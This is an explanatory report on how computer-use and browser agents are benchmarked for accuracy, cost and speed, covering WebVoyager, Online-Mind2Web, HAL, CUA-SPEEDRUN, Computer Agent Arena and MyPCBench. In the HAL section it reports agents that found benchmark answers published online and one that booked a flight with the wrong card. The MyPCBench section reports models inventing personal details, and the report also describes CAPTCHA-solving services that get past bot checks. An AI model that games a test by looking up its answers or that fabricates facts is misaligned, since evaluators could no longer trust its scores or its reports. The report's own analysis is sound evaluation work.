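The browsers came from a company called Anchor. The choice of provider could raise or lower the score, because websites block some providers' internet addresses more often than others. When Microsoft's researchers were collecting training data for Fara-7B, switching to Browserbase, another provider, raised the share of successful runs from 9% to 35% on shopping tasks and from 3% to 11% on flights. On WebVoyager, the same change raised the success rate only from 53% to 55%. Browserbase isn't the best choice for every site,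 and *Fara-1.5* (2026), which presents the next version of the model, describes running each task in Browserbase first and then rerunning the blocked ones without it.

Gemini had one attempt at each task, so its score isn't raised by counting the best of several attempts (best-of-N), which can make a large difference. On WebVoyager, the larger of the two MolmoWeb models averaged 78.2% with single attempts but completed 94.7% of tasks in at least one of four attempts.

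Google kept the default amount of randomness in Gemini's choice of words. This may have helped, since an early version of MolmoWeb scored 68.5% on WebVoyager with some randomness and 61.4% with none. Without randomness, MolmoWeb sometimes kept clicking on the same spot after the click had failed.

The choice of tasks probably had the largest effect on the WebVoyager score. Google moved outdated dates into the future and removed tasks that were still impossible, such as checking the price of an iPhone that Apple no longer sold in the requested version. This left 559 of the original 643. If Gemini had failed all 84 excluded tasks, its score on the full set would have been

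0.889 × 559 / 643 ≈ 77.3%

According to Akkil and colleagues, among the other companies Convergence removed 3 tasks, Skyvern 8 and Browser Use 55, while OpenAI did not say how many it removed. The same calculation lowers Browser Use's score from 89% to 81.4%, four points above Gemini's, although the two published scores are almost identical. Akkil and colleagues add that many of the tasks Browser Use called impossible were merely difficult.

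Even the new dates can affect how hard a task is. An agent booking a hotel for next month may need one click to reach the right page of the calendar, while a date eight months away takes several. Google doesn't say how far ahead it moved the dates, so the change could have made the tasks easier or harder than in other companies' tests.

Three people judged each run, and the majority decided whether it had succeeded. Voting reduces random mistakes without favouring a higher or lower score. If each person were wrong about 10% of the runs, and their mistakes were independent, the majority would be wrong about

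3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

of them, though voting can't correct a mistake that all three tend to make. On Online-Mind2Web, the benchmark's organisers also validated the results independently.

Using people instead of WebJudge made a large difference. Yutori lists WebJudge scores of 57.3% for Gemini and 58.3% for Operator, which puts Operator slightly ahead. Google's raters scored Gemini almost 12 points higher than WebJudge did, even though they had to check that the agent's final answer was correct and WebJudge doesn't see that answer. Either WebJudge rejected many good runs or the raters were lenient on other points. Different people rated Operator, so Gemini's 7.7-point lead on the human leaderboard is less certain than it looks.

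Gemini's lead came entirely from the medium and hard tasks. Careerflow's *Submit Your Agent for Evaluation* lists its scores as 77.1% on easy tasks, 71.3% on medium and 55.4% on hard. Operator had scored six points higher on the easy tasks but 12 to 13 points lower on the others.

### What one setup makes equal

Browserbase gave all four models the same tasks and prompts and tested them on the same websites on the same day. A sold-out hotel or a redesigned page would therefore have affected all four, whereas it could easily distort a comparison between tests made months apart. The models ran in Stagehand, Browserbase's open-source framework for browser agents, with up to 50 steps on Online-Mind2Web and 75 on WebVoyager. They also had the same timeouts and "stealth" settings, which help an automated browser avoid bot detection. People judged the results.

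The setup also seems to have restored a common set of tasks. Browserbase published 3,772 human-checked results, which is exactly what four models would produce on every task in both benchmarks:

4 × (300 + 643) = 3,772

This suggests that Browserbase counted all 643 WebVoyager tasks, including the 84 that Google had excluded. Gemini's score of 79.9% fits 514 successes out of 643. It can't come from a single run of the 559 tasks Google kept, because 446 successes would give 79.8% and 447 would give 80.0%. If many of the 84 excluded tasks were still impossible, they could explain Gemini's whole nine-point drop.

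*MolmoWeb* offers some support for this. It tested Gemini in Browserbase's browsers without the impossible tasks and reports 88.6%, almost the same as Google's 88.9%. But the test also allowed 100 steps, restarted runs that ended in browser errors and used WebVoyager's lenient model judge. Fara-7B scored 73.5% with that judge but 62% with human reviewers working for Browserbase. The close match with Google's score may therefore be partly luck.

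The extra tasks probably don't explain all of the drop in OpenAI's WebVoyager score. If OpenAI had also excluded 84 tasks and its model failed all of them, including them would lower its score from 87.0% to about 76%, still well above the 61.0% that Browserbase measured. The remaining gap is similar in size to the one between Operator and the API model on Online-Mind2Web.

### What one setup can't make equal

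The same step limit can affect some models more than others. In Microsoft's WebVoyager runs, OpenAI's API model averaged 38 actions per task, compared with about 17 for GPT-5 in a harness that labelled the elements on the page. The API model's runs also varied greatly in length, so a 75-step limit would probably have stopped some that might have succeeded. A company with a fixed budget per task may want to count those as failures, but the comparison would be less informative for one that can afford longer runs.

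Models can also face different obstacles in the same browser. One that starts by searching Google may have to get past a CAPTCHA that another avoids by going straight to the right website.

A shared prompt isn't neutral either, because developers train models with particular action names, screenshot sizes and ways of reporting an answer. When Google tested Claude on AndroidWorld, the benchmark of phone tasks, it adapted its Gemini prompt, told Claude not to use eleven actions that don't work on a phone, and changed the instructions for giving an answer. Gemini scored 69.7%, compared with 62.1% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 56.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Google published its prompts, but it had less reason than Anthropic to keep looking for one that worked better with Claude.

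In Browserbase's test, the older Sonnet 4 also beat Sonnet 4.5 on Online-Mind2Web, by 61.0% to 55.0%. The difference is 18 tasks, or about 1.5 standard errors, so it could be due to chance. Sonnet 4.5 was two points ahead on WebVoyager.

Yutori ran the models in its own setup to get its WebJudge scores, in which Sonnet 4.5 leads by almost 12 points. It took the human-judged scores listed beside them from Google's announcement, so the two rankings reflect different runs and harnesses as well as different judges.

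In a separate test, people compared the models' work on web-monitoring jobs from Yutori's own product. They preferred Yutori's Navigator to Sonnet 4.5 in 53.4% of comparisons, to Sonnet 4 in 61.6% and to Gemini 2.5 in 79.4%. Yutori concluded that Sonnet 4.5 was "likely underrated" in earlier benchmarks. These jobs mostly involve gathering information, and Yutori sells a competing model, but all the models used the same browser infrastructure. Using a common setup can make the ranking fair for that setup, but the models might rank differently in another.

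Browserbase, Google's partner, had its own interest in the result. It says its infrastructure helped "train, evaluate, and deploy" the new Gemini models. If Gemini was trained in Browserbase's browsers, it may have been better adapted to them than rival models were. Browserbase also hosted Google's public demo, so a good result for Gemini was good publicity for both companies.

There is no evidence that Browserbase deliberately favoured Gemini. It measured lower scores for Gemini than Google did, and it published the trace and verdict for every run and software for repeating the tests. However, a chart in Google DeepMind's *Introducing the Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model* (2025) shows Gemini above 70% on Online-Mind2Web in Browserbase's harness, while the table in the model card gives 65.7%. Browserbase had run more than 200 experiments, so the two figures may come from different runs.

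### The CAPTCHA that Gemini didn't solve

On the day of the release, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison tried Google's demo on Browserbase's site, choosing an example task that asked Gemini to find the most controversial post on Hacker News, a technology forum. Gemini went to Google first, which showed it a CAPTCHA that required selecting the motorcycles in a grid of pictures. The puzzle was solved after a few rounds, and the search went ahead.

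Willison (2025), in *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use can solve Google's own CAPTCHAs*, credited the model with solving a CAPTCHA, but the model's log already gave some reason for doubt. Gemini had listed six squares to click, decided that it couldn't click them all at once and tried to press "Skip" instead. On the next turn, it noted that it had clicked in the wrong place.

Willison (2025) withdrew the post after learning that Browserbase has its own CAPTCHA solver. A longer video showed that Browserbase had solved the puzzle while Gemini was still reasoning about it. He deleted his social media posts about the claim or added links to the correction.

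VentureBeat's *Google's AI can now surf the web for you* also credited Gemini with solving a motorcycle CAPTCHA in Browserbase's demo. Browserbase's solver probably solved that CAPTCHA too, although Willison's correction covers only his own run.

Both reporters were watching a product and attributed everything it did to the model. Readers of a benchmark score can make the same mistake. If Browserbase's solver was active during the common test, it was available to all four models, so it wouldn't by itself have given one an unfair advantage. But it could have raised all their scores above what the models would achieve in an ordinary browser.

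Testers also disagree about how to count CAPTCHAs. Akkil and colleagues let a person solve them and allow a retry if a CAPTCHA stops a run. The developers of Agent-E counted them as failures. Google treats bypassing a CAPTCHA as a risky action that developers can block, and VentureBeat reports that Gemini asks for the user's confirmation before clicking a CAPTCHA checkbox. A run with no user present could therefore fail where a customer would simply approve the click.

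### The Stagehand board in 2026

Browserbase's framework also has a public leaderboard for newer models. The scores below come from Stagehand (2026), which last updated them on June 3.

| Model | Accuracy | Cost per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 90.6% | $0.52 | 530 s |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 83.3% | $0.45 | 185 s |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.2% | $1.28 | 149 s |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 71.8% | $0.03 | 113 s |
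| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69.1% | $0.77 | 116 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.7% | $0.48 | 161 s |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 61.9% | $0.17 | 182 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.5% | $0.57 | 215 s |
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 42.9% | $0.08 | 161 s |
| GPT-5.4 | 42.9% | $0.40 | 229 s |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.1% | $0.06 | 67 s |

The board doesn't list its tasks, step limit, prompts or grader. Stagehand's *Evaluations & Metrics* explains that the testing software can run anything from single page functions to whole benchmarks such as WebVoyager, either in a local browser or on Browserbase. It links to the board but doesn't specify which of these the scores come from.

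The test appears to be small, because nine of the eleven scores are exact multiples of 1/42, such as 35/42 for Opus 4.8 and 18/42 for GPT-5.4. The software attempts each task three times by default, so 42 results could come from only 14 tasks. If they came from 42 separate tasks, the 95% interval for Opus 4.8 would run from about 72% to 95%. Fable 5's score isn't a multiple of 1/42 but matches 29/32, so Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, the two leading models, may not have taken the same test.

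GPT-5.4's score of 42.9% on the Stagehand board is the strangest result. Yutori lists the model at 92.8% on Online-Mind2Web, and an agent that Microsoft built on it to generate training data for Fara-1.5 scored 83.4% on the same benchmark with WebJudge. GPT-5.5 scored 33 points higher than GPT-5.4 on the Stagehand board, but the two models were only seven points apart on Yutori's Navi-Bench v2. This makes it more likely that something in Stagehand's setup didn't suit GPT-5.4 than that harder tasks alone caused the drop, although with so few results it could also be chance.

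The board also reverses part of the 2025 result. Gemini 2.5 Computer Use beat Sonnet 4.5 by almost 11 points on Online-Mind2Web in Browserbase's test, but trails it by almost 17 points on the board. Both tests came from Browserbase, so a common setup from one company doesn't guarantee a stable ranking when the tasks or software change.

The board is too old to include any GPT-6 models. The 180-task test in Browser Use's *Best model for browser agents* (2026), updated on October 29, includes them, but it didn't use the same setup for every model. The major labs' models ran in an open-source harness called BrowserCode, while Browser Use's model ran in the company's own agent.

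## Cost and speed: the Holistic Agent Leaderboard and cua-speedrun

Two agents with the same score can differ many times over in price or speed. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a project led from Princeton University, lists a cost beside every score. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) reports 21,730 attempts at tasks from nine benchmarks, which cost about $40,000 in total. Online-Mind2Web was the most expensive benchmark, at over $450 per evaluation on average. The researchers left out Claude Opus 4.1 because they expected it to cost about $20,000.

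HAL has 22 evaluations on the 300 Online-Mind2Web tasks. Ten model settings ran in both Browser Use, which controls the page through browser-automation software, and SeeAct, which works from screenshots. Two DeepSeek models ran only in Browser Use. The figures below come from HAL's *Browser-Use* and *SeeAct* pages.

| Model and reasoning effort | Browser Use score | Browser Use cost | SeeAct score | SeeAct cost |
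|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, medium | 32.0% | $736 | 42.3% | $171 |
| o3, medium | 29.0% | $372 | 39.0% | $259 |
| o4-mini, high | 20.0% | $298 | 32.0% | $229 |
| o4-mini, low | 18.3% | $201 | 31.7% | $162 |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.3% | $237 | 30.3% | $271 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 40.0% | $1,577 | 36.7% | $246 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, high | 39.3% | $1,610 | 36.7% | $326 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 38.3% | $926 | 28.3% | $292 |
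| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, high | 39.3% | $1,152 | 30.3% | $368 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 29.0% | $8.83 | 26.7% | $5.03 |

Claude Sonnet 4 completed 120 tasks in Browser Use and 110 in SeeAct, so its cost per success was:

Browser Use: $1,577 / 120 ≈ $13.10

SeeAct: $246 / 110 ≈ $2.20

Browser Use cost 6.4 times as much and scored 3.3 points higher, so each of its ten extra successes cost about $133. The difference in scores could be due to chance, since its standard error is about 4 points.

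Kapoor and colleagues conclude that Claude models do better in Browser Use and OpenAI models in SeeAct. GPT-4.1 is an exception, scoring six points higher in Browser Use. But all four settings of OpenAI's reasoning models scored 10 to 13 points higher in SeeAct, which is too consistent to be chance. Someone who had tested the harnesses only with Claude would have chosen Browser Use for GPT-5 and paid four times as much for a lower score.

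### The Pareto frontier

An agent is on the *Pareto frontier* if no other agent scores higher without costing more, or costs less without scoring lower. Claude Sonnet 4 in Browser Use is not on it, because GPT-5 in SeeAct scored higher for about a ninth of the price.

By that definition o4-mini at low effort in SeeAct would be on the frontier, since nothing cheaper scored higher. But HAL uses a stricter rule, which allows for mixing agents. Suppose a company sends about 95% of its tasks to GPT-5 in SeeAct, chosen at random, and the rest to Gemini 2.0 Flash in Browser Use. It would spend about $162, the same as for o4-mini, and could expect a score of

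0.95 × 42.3 + 0.05 × 29.0 ≈ 41.7%

That is ten points more than o4-mini scored. Only three of the 22 runs remain on HAL's frontier: GPT-5 in SeeAct and Gemini 2.0 Flash in both harnesses.

Higher reasoning effort rarely moved an agent towards the frontier. Across HAL's benchmarks, it lowered the score or left it unchanged in 21 of 36 comparisons. Claude Sonnet 4 did not benefit from it in either harness here.

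### How far to trust the costs

HAL uses Weave, a monitoring tool from Weights & Biases, to log every model call. According to Weights & Biases' *Why does my Weave cost or token estimate differ from my provider*, Weave estimates cost by multiplying the token counts in the model provider's response by prices from a fixed table. This estimate can differ from the bill.

According to a notice dated October 5, 2026, on HAL's Online-Mind2Web leaderboard, the software counted some responses twice, which exactly doubled the listed cost of the affected models but left others correct. HAL has not yet recalculated the figures or identified the affected rows. If only the Browser Use figure for Claude Sonnet 4 is doubled, Browser Use actually costs 3.2 times as much as SeeAct with that model, not 6.4 times. If only the SeeAct figure is doubled, Browser Use costs 12.8 times as much. SeeAct is much cheaper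 in either case, but the $13.10 and $2.20 figures could each be twice the real amount.

HAL's costs also don't include the caching discount that providers give when a prompt begins with text they have recently processed. Agents resend much of the same text on every turn, so a customer who uses caching could pay considerably less.

Prices change quickly. OpenAI had cut o3's price by 80% since its release. HAL once listed DeepSeek V3's run at $36.82, which put it on the frontier. It now lists the same score at $214.74, so the run is no longer on the frontier. Kapoor and colleagues therefore also compare agents by the number of tokens they use, which price changes don't affect.

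The leaderboard is now mainly useful for its method. Princeton University's *HAL* site says the team has stopped adding models while it works on measuring reliability, and the newest model in the Online-Mind2Web table dates from August 2025.

### Failures with different costs

Cost per success doesn't distinguish between kinds of failure. To see what agents had done, Kapoor and colleagues used Docent, a tool that uses language models to search trajectories for particular kinds of behaviour, and checked a sample of its findings by hand. They did this on four HAL benchmarks other than Online-Mind2Web, so the findings may not apply equally to it.

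Some agents used the wrong credit card to book a flight. Such a run scores zero on a benchmark, the same as one in which the agent admits it can't find an answer, though a customer would much prefer the admission. On the web benchmark AssistantBench, agents found the official answer online in eight cases, on Hugging Face or in a paper, so those successes are not evidence of skill.

The trajectories also revealed faults in the tests. On three benchmarks, agents ran into obstacles such as a crashed browser or a missing file in about 40% of failed tasks. The harness supplied with an airline customer-service benchmark gave agents examples from the test. Kapoor and colleagues discovered this only after spending about $1,000 on runs, which they discarded.

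Agents that checked their work were 13 to 87% more likely to succeed, depending on the benchmark. This is a correlation, and checking may be easier when a task is already going well. Still, it suggests that removing checks to cut costs could raise the cost per success.

### Where the time goes

HAL doesn't rank agents by speed because it runs tasks on hundreds of machines at once, and the resulting queues and rate limits (caps on how many requests a provider accepts) would make the timings unrepresentative.

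For *OSWorld-Human* (2025), Abhyankar and colleagues studied time more closely by timing Agent S2 with GPT-4.1 on 37 OSWorld tasks. The agent took 12 minutes to double-space two paragraphs, which they estimate would take a typical user under 30 seconds. Creating a restricted user account took it over 40 minutes and all 50 permitted steps.

Planning the next action and reflecting on the last one took 75 to 94% of the time, depending on the application. Grounding took about 3 to 6%, because a small model did it from a single screenshot. Taking screenshots and carrying out the actions together took less than 6%, so a faster desktop would have made little difference to this agent's speed.

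Abhyankar and colleagues also found that a late step could take three times as long as an early one. The harness sent the model the full history on every turn, so at step 10 the model had to read the screenshots, plans and reflections from the nine steps before. If the instructions and current screen take b tokens and each past step adds h, then over n steps the model reads

nb + hn(n − 1)/2 tokens

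With b = 3,000 and h = 1,500, a 10-step run requires reading 97,500 tokens, and a 50-step run requires about 2 million, roughly 20 times as many for five times the steps. Caching reduces the effect of this growth. A harness can also reduce it by dropping old screenshots, but the agent may then lose information they contained.

Wasted steps are therefore doubly expensive. The leading agents took 1.4 times as many steps as the minimum Abhyankar and colleagues counted for each task when every click or keystroke is a step. They took 2.7 times the minimum when actions that a person could do together without looking at the screen again count as one step. In the spreadsheet program, this grouping cuts the average minimum from 13.6 steps to 5.9.

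To combine success with efficiency, Abhyankar and colleagues weight each completed task by the number of steps needed divided by the number taken. Agent S2 with Gemini 2.5 completed 41.4% of tasks, but its weighted score was 28.2% when the steps needed were counted as single actions and 17.4% when they were counted as groups of actions. The 17.4% score is partly due to harnesses of the time that allowed only one action per turn, a limit no model could have avoided.

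### Timing agents on the same machines

*CUA-SPEEDRUN* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026), from Carnegie Mellon University, introduces a common speed test for agents. Every agent works on the same kind of virtual machine, receives screenshots of the same size and uses the mouse and keyboard through the same interface. Timing runs from when the agent receives the instruction until it finishes or reaches its limit, which excludes starting the machine, preparing the task and grading the result. The software separately records how long the desktop takes to carry out actions and return screenshots, and attributes the rest of the time to the agent.

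To save money, the researchers use 52 tasks from OSWorld 2.0 and 50 from OSWorld, the latter selected from 295 that passed a check for internet dependence. They looked for a small set on which earlier agents had shown the same spread of successes and failures as on the full set. They tested the method by predicting the score of an agent not used in the selection. The prediction was off by an average of 2.2 points with 50 OSWorld tasks, but by more than 4 with 49 or 51, so the lower error is probably partly due to luck.

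They tested 56 combinations of model, effort and harness on OSWorld and 21 on OSWorld 2.0. The table gives a selection. Scores include partial credit, and times and costs are averages per task.

| Model and effort | OSWorld score | Time | Cost | OSWorld 2.0 score | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, low | 90.8% | 90 s | $0.53 | 68.2% | 904 s | $6.34 |
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 91.6% | 127 s | $0.71 | 76.9% | 1,237 s | $8.18 |
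| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low | 91.6% | 127 s | $0.11 | 35.3% | 1,387 s | $1.88 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, medium | 91.6% | 250 s | $0.22 | 59.9% | 2,052 s | $2.91 |
| Claude Opus 5, low | 87.6% | 86 s | $0.39 | 52.1% | 1,386 s | $10.01 |
| Kimi K3, maximum | 89.6% | 444 s | $0.50 | 28.5% | 4,825 s | $5.63 |
| Muse Spark 1.3, minimal | 61.6% | 264 s | $0.08 | 34.0% | 1,516 s | $0.39 |

The top scores on OSWorld are almost no help in choosing an agent, because one task is worth two points and the standard error at a score of 90% is about four points. The agents differ clearly in time and cost. Kimi K3 at maximum effort and GPT-6 Astra at high effort both score 89.6%, but Kimi K3 takes 4.4 times as long. Gemini 3.8 Flash matches the best score for less than a sixth of Astra's price. It misses the frontier for speed by 0.3 seconds, far less than the variation between runs.

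The ranking changes on the longer tasks of OSWorld 2.0, where every agent on the speed frontier is a version of GPT-6 Astra. Gemini 3.8 Flash at low effort falls to 35.3%, and Claude Opus 5 also falls well behind. However, Aggarwal and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5 there only at low effort, and it scored about 70% in other tests of OSWorld 2.0. None of the open-weight models, which anyone can download, is on the speed or cost frontier for either benchmark.

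Astra's results were also very consistent. In five runs at low effort, it fully completed 44 of the 50 OSWorld tasks at least once and 42 every time. In ten runs, GPT-5 in Agent S3 had completed about 78% of OSWorld's tasks at least once but only 36% every time. The tasks and number of runs differ, but the gap between the share of tasks completed at least once and the share completed every time has narrowed a great deal.

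### Fewer turns, less time

More reasoning can make an agent faster. Raising the reasoning effort of Gemini 3 Flash Preview, an older model, from low to medium cut its average time per OSWorld task from 492 seconds to 268 and raised its score from 33.6% to 57.6%. The model wrote more than twice as many tokens but needed 32.5 calls per task instead of 56. At low effort, it kept repeating actions that didn't work, such as entering spreadsheet text through key combinations.

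Extra thinking stops helping at some point, and that point depends on the task. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, going from low to medium effort doubled the time on OSWorld without improving the score, but raised the score on OSWorld 2.0 by almost 25 points. Going from medium to high effort on OSWorld 2.0 added only 0.2 points and took 49% longer.

Batching actions saved time without lowering the score. When the researchers limited Astra at extra-high effort to one action per turn, it still scored 91.6%, but its average time rose from 127 to 183 seconds.

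The better harness could depend on the effort setting. GPT-5.6 Luna at low effort scored 61.8% in 74 seconds when called directly and 75.6% in 145 seconds inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. At medium effort, it scored 75.6% in 119 seconds when called directly and 67.6% in 189 seconds inside Codex. Calling the model directly at medium effort therefore matched Codex's low-effort score in 26 fewer seconds. With 50 tasks, the differences in score are less certain than those in time.

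### What can distort a timing

OSWorld's standard software waits two seconds after every action so that the application can respond. This pause makes up most of the roughly 2.5 seconds that a click takes. An agent that takes 50 actions one at a time spends 100 seconds in these pauses, almost as long as the 112 seconds that the students in the original study typically needed for a whole task. An agent that batches its actions avoids many of these pauses.

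Removing the pauses can make tasks take longer. Aggarwal and colleagues built a faster connection that returns a screenshot within 2 to 28 milliseconds. It cut the desktop's processing time from 12.7 seconds per task to 0.3, but Astra's total time rose from 89.5 seconds to 99.0. In one run, Astra opened the Save As dialog and received a screenshot from before the dialog had appeared. It asked for another, which came 5.8 seconds later. The average number of turns rose from 5.9 to 8.2, and the cost from $0.53 to $0.91. With five runs of each version, the slowdown is too large to be chance. A model trained on the faster connection might learn to wait a tenth of a second and finish sooner overall.

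The effect of server load on measured times is harder to remove. A model's owner can speed it up, slow it down or serve it to more customers at once, so the same test will give a different time next month. Claude Opus 5 at low effort beat Astra by less than four seconds on OSWorld, although it wrote more tokens. When the researchers recalculated both times as if each model produced 100 tokens per second, Astra was faster. The measured time better reflects what customers experienced that week, while the recalculated time better shows which agent does the job with less work.

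Network delay matters most for agents that take many turns. For the fast connection, Aggarwal and colleagues put the agent and the desktop in the same region, where communication took about 5 milliseconds per request. If a product's desktop were on another continent and this added 0.2 seconds to each exchange, Astra would take about a second longer on a typical OSWorld task, while an agent that took 200 turns would take 40 seconds longer.

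Average times can also mislead because they include failed tasks. Giving up early lowers an agent's average, while getting stuck until it hits its limit raises the average even if it finishes most tasks quickly. GPT-5.6 Luna had the shortest average time on OSWorld, but it scored 61.8%, which makes its speed much less useful. Rerunning it on the tasks it failed may not help, since agents often fail the same tasks each time.

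### A person watching and a company running thousands

Someone waiting at the screen cares about the total time and the pauses between actions. On OSWorld, Astra at low effort averaged about 15 seconds per turn and then carried out several actions in a burst. This is efficient, but it gives the person less chance to stop a mistake than an agent that checks the screen after each action. For this user, saving 40 seconds may easily be worth the extra 40 cents.

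A company with 10,000 similar tasks to finish overnight can run them in parallel. At the OSWorld averages, Gemini 3.8 Flash at low effort would cost about $1,080 and Astra at extra-high effort $7,080, for the same expected score. With 100 machines, either would finish in about three and a half hours. Kimi K3 at maximum effort would take about 12 hours, if the rate limits allowed 100 agents at once. Speed would then matter mainly because slower runs add to the cost of renting the machines.

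The company also has to find out which tasks succeeded. If an attempt costs a, checking it costs c and a share p succeeds, the cost per success is

(a + c) / p

By HAL's listed figures, Gemini 2.0 Flash in Browser Use costs about $0.10 per success and GPT-5 in SeeAct about $1.35, not counting the cost of checking results. If a person spends $2 worth of time checking each result, the costs per success rise to $7.00 and $6.07. GPT-5 becomes cheaper once a check costs more than about $1.15, or a minute and a half of work at $45 an hour. A cheap agent with a low success rate makes sense only where checking is nearly free, for instance where a script can do it.

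## Computer Agent Arena and shipped products: what users get

*Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets users write the tasks and decide what counts as success, which researchers usually do for a benchmark. A user picks Windows or Ubuntu, chooses one of more than 600 starting setups or uploads files, and writes a task, such as sending a CV from the desktop to a "Jobs" channel in Slack. Two unnamed agents attempt the task at the same time on identical virtual machines. The user watches a replay of both attempts, picks the better one or declares a tie, and marks each as correct, partially correct or wrong. The site reveals which agents they were only after the user has judged them.

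Computer Agent Arena collected 3,418 votes and kept 2,201, from 1,058 users. It removed duplicate and off-topic requests, and agents that got less than 10% of their first 100 tasks right. More than three quarters of the users were paid crowd workers, so they may have made up some of the tasks for the study.

### From votes to a ranking

A simple count of wins would favour an agent that happened to meet weak opponents. The researchers therefore fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each agent a strength and finds the strengths that best explain all the votes together, with a tie counting as half a win. They put the results on the Elo scale, best known from chess. If agents A and B have ratings E_A and E_B, the model predicts that A beats B with probability

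1 / (1 + 10^((E_B − E_A)/400))

Claude Sonnet 4 leads Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 27 points, so it should beat it about 54% of the time. It leads Gemini 2.5 Pro by 338 points and should beat it about 87% of the time.

| Agent | Rating | Votes | Runs marked correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1167 | 416 | 52.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1140 | 507 | 52.3% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 1092 | 533 | 49.9% |
| Operator | 1064 | 511 | 37.4% |
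| CoAct-1 | 1043 | 110 | 41.8% |
| OpenCUA | 1023 | 109 | 38.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1023 | 425 | 35.8% |
| GPT-5 | 1002 | 108 | 34.3% |
| o4-mini | 895 | 266 | 15.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 895 | 504 | 15.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 837 | 432 | 8.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 829 | 377 | 11.8% |

CoAct-1, which can write code as well as click, scored about 60% on the repaired OSWorld tasks, where Claude Sonnet 4 scored no more than 44%. In the arena, CoAct-1 came fifth, and users marked its runs correct less often than Sonnet 4's, by ten percentage points. GPT-5, which did well on OSWorld inside added harnesses, came eighth in the arena. It ran there in a plain harness that showed it only screenshots and its last five steps, so its low rank may be due more to the harness than to the model.

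Wang and colleagues attribute CoAct-1's drop to the tasks and the tools. Users' requests averaged about 17 words and often left out details such as where a file was. CoAct-1 did well on technical jobs such as debugging. On everyday tasks, it often wrote code where clicking would have worked better, and when the code failed, the replay didn't show why. Its successful runs averaged only about three steps, which suggests that writing code let it solve narrow problems quickly but didn't help much with other tasks.

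A user watching a replay can also miss a success. If CoAct-1 edited a file correctly without opening it on the screen, the user might have marked the run wrong, and the arena has no final-state check that would correct the mistake. CoAct-1's rating also rests on only 110 votes. By a rough calculation, that makes it uncertain by about 65 points either way, which could put CoAct-1 anywhere from third to eighth. Even third place would be clearly worse than its result on OSWorld, where it led Sonnet 4.

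The researchers also tested whether the choice of tasks affects the ranking. They split 1,000 of the users' tasks into those that resembled OSWorld's and those that didn't, and rated the models separately on each group. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came first in both groups, but UI-TARS-1.5 did better on the tasks that resembled OSWorld's than on the others.

### Whether voters reward style or speed

The arena's results suggest that correctness affects people's votes more than speed or the appearance of competence. Ranking the agents by the share of runs marked correct would move no agent more than two places. When both agents completed the task, users showed no consistent preference for the one that took fewer steps or responded faster.

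The evidence on speed is weaker than it looks because users couldn't vote until both agents had finished. A fast agent therefore saved them no time, though it would have if they had been using it alone.

The correctness labels may also be biased, because the same person filled in the vote and the label on one form, and liking an agent could have influenced both answers. As a check, the researchers had three other people judge each of 100 recordings. Their agreement was fairly good, at 0.78 for correctness and 0.72 for preference, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The labels are therefore unlikely to be mostly personal taste, but people can still agree on a wrong verdict if the recording misleads them all.

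Style did have some influence on users' votes. In 100 cases the researchers examined closely, users sometimes preferred an agent that failed but understood the request, made progress or tried to correct its mistakes. Agents that asked the user one or two questions won more often than those that asked none or many. This may help explain why Operator, which asked useful questions, ranked above CoAct-1 even though users marked fewer of Operator's runs correct. A failed run that leaves most of the work done may help someone who has to finish the job more than one that leaves a mess, so some of these votes reflect a real difference in usefulness.

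### MyPCBench: one person's files and accounts

None of the arena's preset websites require a login, which rules out much of what people do on their own computers. *MyPCBench* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2026) fills a Linux desktop with the records of Michael Scott, the office manager from the television series *The Office*. He is already logged in to 17 imitation websites, modelled on services such as Gmail, Chase, Delta and DoorDash. They contain 1,812 bank transactions, 2,398 emails and 402 food orders, among other records. The records are consistent across sites, so a trip to Philadelphia appears in his bookings, bank account, calendar, email and messages.

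The researchers read 2,749 requests from users of OpenClaw, a personal AI assistant, and adapted some of them into 184 tasks. In one, the agent must send Pam $100 after checking that she is in the contacts. In another, it must use past orders to work out how much Michael usually tips on food deliveries, because the answer isn't written in any file.

Each task has between 3 and 13 criteria. For each criterion, a Gemini model reads the agent's actions and screenshots and decides whether the agent met it. A task counts as complete only if the agent met all of its criteria. Every agent had up to 100 turns and could use both the screen and a command line.

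| Model | Tasks completed | Partial score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55.4% | 81.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39.1% | 65.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 29.3% | 54.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 19.0% | 48.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B | 7.6% | 42.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 2.7% | 7.0% |

Tasks that involved more applications were harder. Opus 4.6 completed 66% of the tasks with one application and 36% of the 22 tasks with seven or more. GPT-5.5 completed only one of those 22. The models' most common faults were stopping too soon (354 unmet criteria) and never opening a required application (323). The two GPT models accounted for about two thirds of the cases of stopping too soon. The six models invented personal details in only 31 cases.

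Some failures had more to do with an agent's method than with what it found. In one task, Claude read project data through a website's API, which would have been fine for a user who only wanted the information, but the judge failed it because it never opened the three projects on the screen.

The instructions also had a large effect. Jang and colleagues told the GPT and Qwen agents to use the command line for reading data and the screen for doing the work. In an early run without this hint, GPT-5.5's partial score was about 24 points lower with a command line than without one. With the hint, it was 3.6 points higher. A few sentences in the prompt therefore changed the command line's effect by almost 28 points, more than the gap between GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 4.6. Claude did not get the hint because it already divided its work between the two tools, so comparisons between Claude and the other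 models partly reflect different prompts.

### Default effort and usage limits

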